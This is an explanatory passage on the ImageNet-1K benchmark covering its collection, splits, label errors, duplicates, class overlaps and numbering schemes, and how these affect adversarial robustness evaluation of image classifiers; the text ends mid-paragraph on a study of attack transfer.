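# The ImageNet-1K benchmark: classes, splits, preprocessing and their effect on adversarial evaluation

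## What is ImageNet-1K, and what does it mean to attack a classifier on it?

ImageNet-1K is a collection of about 1.4 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, such as ostrich, strawberry, whippet and container ship. Researchers use it to train image classifiers, which are programs that name what is in a photograph, and to measure their accuracy. They also use it to study adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. An attack is a search for such an alteration, and a classifier is robust to the extent that attacks on it fail.

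### The database and the competition subset

Two collections are called ImageNet. The larger is a database that Jia Deng, Li Fei-Fei and others published in 2009 to try to cover most English nouns with photographs. They organised it by WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms into sets called synsets, each of which stands for one concept. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets as of August 2014.

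The smaller collection comes from the yearly ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), which began in 2010. The organisers picked 1,000 of the synsets for the competition, changed the list in 2011 and again in 2012, and then kept it. ImageNet-1K is the 2012 list with its photographs. Papers also call it ILSVRC 2012 or, very often, just "ImageNet", so "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means accuracy on the 1,000-class subset.

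The subset became the usual test largely because it stayed the same. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers fixed its categories and images as a standard benchmark while the rest of ImageNet kept growing, so results from different years could be compared. It was also far bigger than PASCAL VOC, the competition it was modelled on, whose 2012 edition had 20 classes and 21,738 images. Large convolutional neural networks, which learn small filters and slide them across the whole picture, changed the ImageNet competition in 2012, a year the organisers describe as a turning point. ImageNet's download page still lists the 2012 set as the database's "most highly-used subset". Nearly all published scores are measured on its validation set of 50,000 photographs.

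### From a photograph to 1,000 scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red is (255, 0, 0). A picture $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide is an array of $h \times w \times 3$ numbers. Most classifiers for ImageNet-1K take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the common convention of writing these numbers as one vector $x$ and scaling them to run from 0 to 1, so that one step on the original scale becomes 1/255, or about 0.004.

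A classifier is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into 1,000 scores, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The last stage of the network usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. This doesn't change the predicted class, because the conversion keeps the scores in the same order.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs whose predicted class equals the label. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct if the label is among five guesses. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label but may show several things. Their example is a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple, so a program cannot tell which one to name. Robustness studies mostly report top-1. A program that guesses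 at random gets 0.1% on top-1 and 0.5% on top-5.

### What counts as an adversarial example

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Among other networks, they attacked AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They made hardly visible changes to photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and it labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps.

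Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. Most later work on ImageNet-1K fixes the size of the change in advance and asks whether any change that small will do. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define success in this way. Take a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The attacker has to find a change $\delta$ such that

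$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

In words, the classifier's top answer is wrong, the change stays within the budget, and all $n$ values of the altered picture stay within the valid pixel range. The range condition goes back to Szegedy and colleagues. This is an untargeted attack, so any of the 999 wrong classes counts as a success. In a targeted attack, one wrong class $t$ is chosen beforehand, and the left-hand condition becomes $\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c = t$.

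The budget is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the picture the same label. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and leave the search for a better one to others.

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of a change $\delta$ as a single number. If an attacker changes one pixel from (120, 64, 200) to (123, 60, 200), then $\delta = (3, -4, 0)$.

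- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, here 4.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, $\sqrt{9+16+0} = 5$.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, $3+4+0 = 7$.

On the 0-to-1 scale, all three norms shrink by a factor of 255. The L∞ norm becomes 4/255, or about 0.0157, which is the usual budget on ImageNet-1K.

The norms differ little for three numbers but greatly for the 150,528 values in an image. An L∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by 4/255, which gives an L2 norm of about 6.1 and an L1 norm of about 2,361. With an L2 budget of 2.0, the attacker can concentrate the change by pushing four values all the way from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone, or spread it by shifting every value by about 1.3/255. A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore has to be reported with its norm and the scale of the pixel values.

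### How an attack finds the change

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why a change of four steps out of 255 can be enough, starting with a simple model, a weighted sum of the input values. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, every change increases the sum. The total increase is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. For a 224 by 224 picture and $\varepsilon = 4/255$, that is 2,361 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its contributions cancel. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work. In their example,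 changing an ImageNet photograph by an amount equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image altered the answer of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network.

Stronger attacks repeat this move many times. They need a loss $L$, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the loss small; an attack keeps the weights as they are and adjusts the picture to make the loss large. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for every one of the 150,528 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The attacker moves each value a short distance $\alpha$ in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget or the legal range, and computes a new gradient at the new point. In the formula for this method, projected gradient descent, the symbol $\Pi$ stands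 for the pulling back, and $S$ for the set of allowed changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

With a budget of 4 and a step of 3, a value that starts at 100 might go to 103, then to 106, and then back to 104.

An attack of this kind can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed one. For networks of useful size, nobody can check every allowed change. An experiment therefore gives an upper bound on the true robustness, as Croce and colleagues point out, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built better attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

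Some evidence suggests that projected gradient descent rarely falls far short of the highest loss it could find. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, and for each image the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. But those images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of very small pictures, and the result covers only attacks that rely on gradients. Current practice is more cautious. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a simple check for any evaluation: a larger budget must raise the success rate, and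 a large enough one should bring it to 100%.

Under that checklist, each study should also state its threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and may change. On ImageNet-1K, researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including the weights, which are needed to compute the gradient directly.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

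Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on the unaltered photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of all tested photographs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A photograph that the model misclassifies before the attack also counts as a failure, because a change of zero is within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attacked photographs on which the attack works, and researchers often attack only the photographs that the model first classified correctly.

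One of the strongest published results shows how the three fit together. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, trained a large network of the Swin type to resist attacks and tested it with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation photographs, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy was 78.62% and robust accuracy 59.68%. In photographs, that is 3,931 right before the attack and 2,984 right after it, so the attack broke 947. The success rate is

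$$\frac{\text{clean} - \text{robust}}{\text{clean}} = \frac{78.62 - 59.68}{78.62} = \frac{947}{3931} \approx 24.1\%.$$

The rate depends on which photographs are counted. Dividing the same 947 by all 5,000 photographs gives 18.9%. Adding the 1,069 that the network had wrong from the start gives 40.3%. An "attack success rate" reported without a definition could be any of these figures.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate also don't always rank models in the same order. Two of the ResNet-50 networks in the ImageNet table of Croce and colleagues show this. The one from the Robustness library has 62.56% clean and 29.22% robust accuracy, and the one from *Fast is better than free* has 55.62% and 26.24%. The Robustness library's network has the higher robust accuracy, but it looks slightly worse by attack success rate, at 53.3% against 52.8%, because it had more correct answers to lose. The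 same table includes an ordinary ResNet-50, trained without regard to attacks, whose accuracy falls from 76.52% to 0.00%. Random guessing would score higher, because a guess is sometimes right, while an attack steers the model away from the correct answer.

### From file to score

Each of these percentages comes from a fixed sequence of operations. For a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, a typical run goes as follows.

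1. Decode the image file into an array of 375 × 500 × 3 whole numbers from 0 to 255.
2. Resize the picture so that its shorter side has 256 pixels, which makes it about 341 by 256.
3. Crop a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the middle.
4. Scale the values to between 0 and 1 by dividing them by 255.
5. Attack: find a change $\delta$ within the budget and add it.
6. Normalise each colour channel by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation.
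7. Classify: compute the 1,000 scores and compare the class with the highest score to the label.

Clean accuracy is measured in the same way, but without step 5. In Croce and colleagues' software, steps 2 to 4 prepare the data, and models that use normalisation apply it internally. The usual attack therefore changes the 150,528 values that remain after the crop, rather than the original image file, and its budget applies to those values on the 0-to-1 scale.

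## How many images are there, and which are used for testing?

ImageNet-1K contains 1,431,167 photographs, divided into three splits: training, validation and test. Machine learning researchers usually adjust a network's weights on the training set, compare versions of the network on the validation set, and measure the final score on the test set. With ImageNet-1K, they nearly always report the score on the validation set instead. The sizes below come from ImageNet's page for the 2017 competition, which used the 2012 data unchanged, and from Russakovsky and colleagues.

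| Split | Images | Images per class | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | withheld |

Most classes have close to the maximum of 1,300 training images. If every class had 1,300, the training set would have only 18,833 more images, so at most 188 classes can have 1,200 or fewer. In the validation set, every class has the same weight, and each image accounts for 2 percentage points of its class's accuracy and 0.002 points of overall accuracy.

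### How the organisers collected and checked the photographs

The training photographs come from the larger ImageNet database. For the validation and test sets, the organisers gathered 150,000 new photographs by the same method. They randomly chose 50,000 for validation and released the remaining 100,000 without labels as the test set, according to ImageNet's 2012 competition page. The new photographs were collected up to three years after the training set, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024).

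The organisers first entered all of each synset's synonyms into search engines. An engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they ran more queries that added a word from a parent synset if that word also appeared in the synset's dictionary definition. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a small, slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Then they repeated the queries in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

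Many of the results were wrong, so the organisers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object. The organisers told workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

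Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more about some classes than others. Russakovsky and colleagues note that five people might have to agree before one can trust that a picture shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer for "cat". The organisers therefore set the number of votes class by class. At least ten workers voted on a first random sample from each class, and the organisers used these votes to compute how likely a picture was to belong to the class after any given pattern of votes. For the remaining pictures, they collected votes until that probability reached a fixed threshold. For example, if three yes votes out of three meant a 90% probability and five out of five meant 98%, three votes would not be enough to reach a threshold of 95%.

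*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query used to find an image determined the label it would get if it was accepted. Workers could only accept or reject that label, and nobody asked them whether another of the 1,000 classes would fit better. The organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%, but audits of the validation set have since found a much higher error rate.

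### Why the validation set serves as the test set

The organisers withheld the test labels so that nobody could tune a program to them. Participants sent their predictions to a server, which computed the score. The rules allowed two submissions a week.

A team from the Chinese company Baidu broke this rule. ImageNet (2015) reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48. The organisers said this was unfair because a team that can test many slightly different programs can pick the one that happens to do best on the test images, and can also use the results to decide which methods to develop further. They declared the team's results not directly comparable with others and asked it not to use the server or enter the competition for 12 months. The team apologised.

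The yearly competition is over, and in July 2017 ImageNet (2017) handed its challenges to Kaggle, a website for data competitions. But in July 2026 ImageNet's page still offered the server that scores test-set predictions, with the same limit of two submissions a week. The organisers updated the test set in October 2019, so scores from before and after that date may not be based on exactly the same photographs.

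Most researchers don't use the evaluation server because the validation labels are public, so they can score a model immediately. Attacks also need the correct label to compute the loss, and an attacker doesn't have the labels for the test images. The attacker could instead push the model away from its original predictions, but would still need the server to find out which of those were correct.

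### Choosing models on the same 50,000 photographs

Anyone can test models repeatedly on the validation set, as Baidu's team did on the test set, and no one counts the attempts. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives examples from widely used code. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, measures accuracy on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the version of the model with the best score. The published code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three well-known ways of training image models, prints the validation score under the name "test".

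A rough calculation gives the size of the bias to expect from picking the best score. For a model whose true accuracy is 75%, the luck of which 50,000 photographs are in the set gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0019,$$

or 0.19 percentage points. Someone who tests 100 equally good models and reports the best one will overstate its accuracy by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, which is 0.5 points. With 1,000 models the figure is about 0.6 points. Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the list of models is fixed in advance. A researcher who uses each score to decide what to try next can in principle fit the validation set much more closely. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

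Fregonara and colleagues measured the bias by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks smaller than ImageNet-1K. They chose the best training settings twice, once on a separate validation set and once on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark most like ImageNet-1K, choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the network, and the advantage disappeared on a fresh set of similar images. When they tuned all eight models on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single neighbouring pair swapped places. When they tuned only one model at a time on the test set, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. They drew the settings at random, and concede that tuning by hand, where each result guides the next attempt, could inflate the scores more.

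### ImageNetV2: a second validation set

The most direct evidence for ImageNet-1K comes from ImageNetV2, a new validation set of photographs that nobody had tuned models on. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original collection process. They took pictures that users had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and had at least ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each one.

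"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" showed workers new images and original validation images in the same tasks. Each image received a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The original images averaged 0.71. The paper used the new images to build three test sets of 10,000 images each, with ten per class, and wrong labels were removed by hand.

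| New test set | Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

MatchedFrequency was meant to match the original validation set closely, and it is the version people usually mean by ImageNetV2. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original set to 67.0% on this one, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point, so chance can't explain drops this large.

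Adaptive overfitting was the obvious suspect, but the results don't fit it well. If years of tuning had produced accuracy that existed only on the old photographs, newer models would have gained less on the new ones. In fact they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line describes the relation well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, because the slope and ranking would be the same if tuning had inflated every model's accuracy on the old set by the same amount.

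Researchers have proposed several reasons why heavy reuse of the test images did little harm, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that these reasons probably act in combination. Models resemble one another, so researchers are effectively choosing among fewer distinct models than they have published. Researchers also tend to build only on models that beat the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test images. Having a large number of classes also seems to make overfitting harder.

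Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder than the originals. They also tested a network trained to resist L∞ attacks on their new CIFAR-10 test set. Its results fell almost exactly on the line relating ordinary networks' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on the new one, so resistance to attacks did not help with new photographs.

The new pictures were harder even though workers had selected them just as often. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to noise in the votes. It compares the problem to matching fair coins with rigged ones that always land heads. If you toss each fair coin ten times and keep only those that land heads every time, about one in 1,024, their record will be identical to that of the rigged coins. But on the next ten tosses, they will land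 heads only about half the time.

The same thing happens with photographs. The pictures from Flickr had been through no filter, so more of them were doubtful than in ImageNet. If eight out of ten workers accept a Flickr picture, it is more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model. Let $s$ be the true selection frequency of a picture, the share that an unlimited number of workers would give. Assume that $s$ follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for the originals and $(\alpha, \beta)$ for Flickr. Matching pictures on $n$ votes each then produces the mixture

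$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten votes, 71% of the mixture follows the intended distribution and 29% follows the distribution of the unfiltered pictures. The average true frequency is 0.57 instead of 0.60, an error that more votes reduce but never remove.

To test this on the real data, Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the originals. The originals averaged 85.2% and the new pictures 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Because the conditions of the two experiments differed somewhat, Engstrom and colleagues also redid the matching with the earlier votes. Using five votes per picture instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

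They then estimated how large the drop would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Using the 40 votes uncorrected reduced the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Correcting for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 (± 1.5) by another. By all three estimates, the mismatch in frequencies accounts for more than half of the original drop. The rest could come from adaptive overfitting or from some other difference between the two sets of pictures, and the data can't separate the two.

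So the validation set still ranks models reliably by clean accuracy, but the percentages depend heavily on how people selected the photographs. Both studies measured accuracy on unaltered pictures, so they don't show whether robust accuracy would fall by a similar amount on new photographs.

### Duplicates between training and validation

Before the 2012 competition, the organisers promised to remove any validation or test photograph that was also in the training set, but they missed some. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found 831 training images that are exact copies of validation images. Kisel and colleagues counted the validation images instead and found that 797 of them, 1.6% of the set, have at least one exact copy in the training set.

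These duplicates lower accuracy because the two copies always have different labels, so a network that memorises the training label will get the validation copy wrong. Duplicates usually inflate accuracy, because the model has been trained on the same image with the correct label. Perhaps these ones remain because the organisers looked for duplicates only within each class.

Kisel and colleagues removed the 797 images and measured accuracy again. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned web images rather than ImageNet's labels, rose less, from 84.61% to 85.27%. These percentages imply that EfficientNetV2 got about 215 of the 797 images right (27%) and OpenCLIP about 350 (44%). This difference would be expected if EfficientNetV2 had learned some of the conflicting labels.

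The validation set also contains 29 pairs of identical pictures, again with different labels. A classifier gives both pictures in a pair the same answer, so it must get at least one wrong, but this lowers the highest possible accuracy by only about 0.06 percentage points.

Near duplicates are harder to find. They include crops, edited copies and pictures from the same photo shoot. *When does dough become a bagel?* describes a validation picture of a loudspeaker. Eight of the ten most similar training images show the same equipment, and some of them are labelled "CD player" or "cassette player". Kisel and colleagues found 269 validation images with near duplicates in the training set. Removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points, because most of these copies have the same label.

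### Differences between the two splits

The validation photographs also differ from the training photographs in content, even though the organisers collected both in the same way. Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set, along with many kayaks and other boats, but only kayaks in the validation set. OpenCLIP, which chooses the class whose name best fits the picture, recognised 48% of these validation photographs under the name "canoe" and 100% when the researchers changed the name to "kayak".

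In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training set also contains many pictures of this building, but it includes a much wider range of other planetariums than the validation set does. A model's measured accuracy on this class, with or without an attack, therefore depends mostly on how well it classifies pictures of that one building.

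The training and validation sets may differ in more than a few classes. OpenCLIP scored 86.11% on the training set and 84.61% on the validation set. This gap would be normal for most models, because they are trained on the training set's labels, but OpenCLIP was not.

### Access and blurred faces

ImageNet provides its database only for non-commercial research and education, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* sets similar terms for its copy of the 2012 data. ImageNet (2021) also announced a version with blurred faces to protect the privacy of people who happen to be in the pictures. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* reported a plan to replace the original version with it. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found faces in 17% of the photographs. When they trained and tested 15 networks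 on blurred pictures instead of the originals, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, and for ResNet-50 from 75.5% to 75.0%. Accuracy changed far more for some classes. It fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, two breeds that look almost the same, although few of these pictures contain a human face.

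## What are the thousand classes, and how do they affect attack results?

The thousand classes include 118 dog breeds, among them the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky. An attack that makes a classifier mistake one of these breeds for the other counts as a success, just as it would if the classifier mistook the dog for a container ship. Attack results therefore depend partly on how fine-grained the classes are.

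### How the organisers chose the classes

WordNet arranges its synsets in a hierarchy from general to specific. A whippet is a kind of greyhound, and a greyhound is a kind of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that no class in the competition may be an ancestor of another, so a list that includes "whippet" can't include "greyhound" or "dog". A class may have narrower synsets below it in the full ImageNet database, but the competition ignores them.

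In 2010 the organisers drew synsets at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. They changed 321 in 2011, when competitors also had to locate the object, which is hard for a class such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test whether programs could make finer distinctions.

Sources disagree about the number of dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120, as does ImageNet for a separate dog-recognition task it ran in 2012. But Hugging Face's class list has 118, from Chihuahua to Mexican hairless, followed by 12 wild relatives such as wolves and foxes. Counting the dingo and the dhole, an Asian wild dog, as breeds would give 120, though neither source explains its count.

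The 2011 list on ImageNet's website has 32 dog classes, and the organisers kept 29 of them in 2012. They dropped corgi, greyhound and griffon, which broke the ancestor rule once narrower breeds such as the Pembroke and Cardigan corgis were added. The 90 new classes were therefore 89 breeds and the dhole. To make room, the organisers also dropped other classes, including the raccoon, the clam, clouds and nachos.

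This table shows the number of classes in each group of the 2012 list. The last column shows each group's position when the classes are sorted by WordNet identifier, counting from 0.

| Group | Classes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 398 (118 of them dog breeds) | 0–397 |
| Tools, vehicles, clothes, buildings and other artefacts | 518 | 398–915 |
| Signs, signals, websites and printed matter | 7 | 916–922 |
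| Food and drink, including fruit and vegetables, and hay | 47 | 923–969 |
| Landscapes, and "bubble" | 11 | 970–980 |
| People (baseball player, bridegroom, scuba diver) | 3 | 981–983 |
| Plants and fungi | 15 | 984–998 |
| Toilet tissue | 1 | 999 |

Every class has 50 validation photographs, so dogs make up 11.8% of the images in any accuracy measurement on the whole validation set. Some class names are misleading. For example, "cup" is listed between espresso and eggnog because its synset refers to a kind of punch.

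### Three ways to number the same classes

A classifier outputs a class number, and researchers number the classes in three ways. Most software libraries sort the classes by WordNet identifier, a code such as n01440764 for the tench (a freshwater fish), and number them from 0. The tench is therefore 0, the goldfish is 1 and toilet tissue is 999.

The competition's development kit, a package of labels and scoring code for participants, numbers the classes from 1, in a different order. ImageNet's list, *1000 synsets for Task 2*, begins with the kit fox and the English setter, which are classes 278 and 212 in the sorted list.

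Some networks, many of them from Google's TensorFlow library, have 1,001 outputs. They reserve index 0 for "background", so the index of every ImageNet class moves up by one, with tench going from 0 to 1.

If the model and the label file use different numberings, nearly every correct answer counts as wrong. Suppose that the label file gives pictures of class $c$ the number that the model uses for class $\pi(c)$. The measured accuracy is then

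$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{c} P\big(\text{model predicts } \pi(c) \mid \text{picture shows } c\big).$$

If the class numbers are shuffled, a model's accuracy averaged over all possible shuffles is exactly 0.1%, the same as random guessing, however good the model is. Shifting every number by one usually gives an even lower score. For a model that is 80% accurate, every correct answer is then marked wrong, and only its mistakes can be marked right. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, it would score 0.02%. Real models score somewhat higher because neighbours in the sorted list often look alike, such as quail (85) and partridge (86).

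The error is easy to notice in clean accuracy but much harder after an attack, since a robust accuracy near zero is normal for a network without special training. The opposite error can make a model look robust. If the attack receives the shifted labels but the scoring uses the right ones, the attack pushes the picture away from a class that the model had already rejected, so many predictions stay correct.

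Targeted attacks have a similar problem. Class 207 is the golden retriever in the sorted list but the curly-coated retriever in the 1,001-class version, so an attack can reach its target number but the wrong breed.

Class names are no more reliable as labels. "Crane" is both a bird (134) and a machine (517), and Hugging Face calls the machine "crane_1" to keep them apart. Classes 638 and 639 both begin with "maillot", but according to the definitions Kisel and colleagues quote, the first is "tights for dancers or gymnasts" and the second is a woman's one-piece bathing suit. A program that ignores capitalization will also confuse "Cardigan", a corgi, with "cardigan", the garment.

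### Classes that overlap

The ancestor rule excludes only the overlaps recorded in WordNet's hierarchy, so two classes can still describe the same thing. The clearest case is "laptop" and "notebook". WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as a small compact portable computer. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, the network trained on captioned web images, on the training photographs of both classes. It labeled 35.8% of the photographs in the "laptop" class as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". In the "notebook" class, it labeled 17.2% as "laptop" and 65.8% as "notebook".

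Averaged over the two classes, OpenCLIP was right for 50.8% of the photographs, about the same as guessing at random between the two names. If either name counted as correct, it would be right for 81.7%.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists two more pairs of essentially duplicate classes: "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". In WordNet, a sunglass is a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. Kisel and colleagues found that the organisers lost this meaning when they collected photographs, and both classes now contain sunglasses.

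Other classes contain one another in practice:

- A tusker is any animal with tusks. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) points out that this covers every African elephant and many Indian elephants, both of which have their own classes. WordNet doesn't list "tusker" as their ancestor, so the rule let it through.
- A bathtub is also a tub, and WordNet's definition of a weasel is broad enough to cover minks, polecats and ferrets.
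- A space bar is part of a computer keyboard, and a car wheel is part of a sports car. A photograph of the whole object usually shows the part as well.

Other classes, such as sea anemone and anemone fish, tend to appear in the same photograph, which adds to the problem of images that should have several labels.

Kisel and colleagues identified 151 problem classes in 48 groups by clustering the classes on which a strong network often disagreed with the labels, then reviewing the clusters by hand. OpenCLIP correctly classified 73.47% of the validation photographs in these classes and 86.59% of those in the other classes. Overlaps between classes probably don't cause the whole gap, because the researchers started from classes with high error rates.

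Deciding which classes to merge is hard. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus* (2021) proposes 42 mergers. Some join near-synonyms, such as laptop and notebook. Others join things that only look alike, such as the green lizard and the American chameleon, or an aeroplane's wing and the aeroplane. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* keeps the classes but counts an answer as correct if it means the same as the label or something broader, so "tusker" is correct for an African elephant.

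That work also notes that more accurate models often choose the "correct" one of two equivalent classes because they have learned biases in the labelling. High accuracy on laptops and notebooks may thus come from cues left by differences in how the organisers found the photographs, and an attack that destroys this accuracy may only remove those cues.

The problem has persisted through several attempts to correct the labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to study each class and write a working definition before labelling any pictures, and to rename the class if its name did not fit. They still had to revise definitions during the work.

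### Where untargeted attacks land

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class has a higher score than the label. The linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues used gives an idea of which class this will be. Let $g_c(x) = f(x)_y - f(x)_c$ be the gap between the score of the correct label $y$ and the score of another class $c$. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the gap can shrink by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla g_c(x)\|_1$. Class $c$ therefore draws level with the label at

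$$\varepsilon_c \approx \frac{g_c(x)}{\|\nabla g_c(x)\|_1}.$$

The attacker only has to reach the class with the smallest $\varepsilon_c$. In an invented example, a photograph of a laptop has a gap of 2 for "notebook" and 16 for "container ship", and the gradient's L1 norm is 400 for both. Dividing the gap by the norm gives a required budget of 0.005 (1.3/255) for "notebook" and 0.04 (10.2/255) for "container ship". An attack with the usual budget of 4/255 therefore succeeds, but only by changing "laptop" to "notebook".

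This is only a rough guide, because gradients change as the picture changes. In ordinary networks, gradients are so steep that an attack can reach even distant classes, as when Szegedy and colleagues got a network to classify a series of altered pictures as ostriches. But in a network that resists attacks, an attack may still reach the nearest classes while failing to reach many distant ones.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured which classes networks assign to adversarial images. They studied transfer, in which an attacker builds an image against one network and tries it on another. Their seven networks ranged from AlexNet to two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Starting with the 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly, they ran projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget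 of 38/255 and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that keeps the L2 norm of the change small. This produced 289,244 cases in which an altered image fooled a network.

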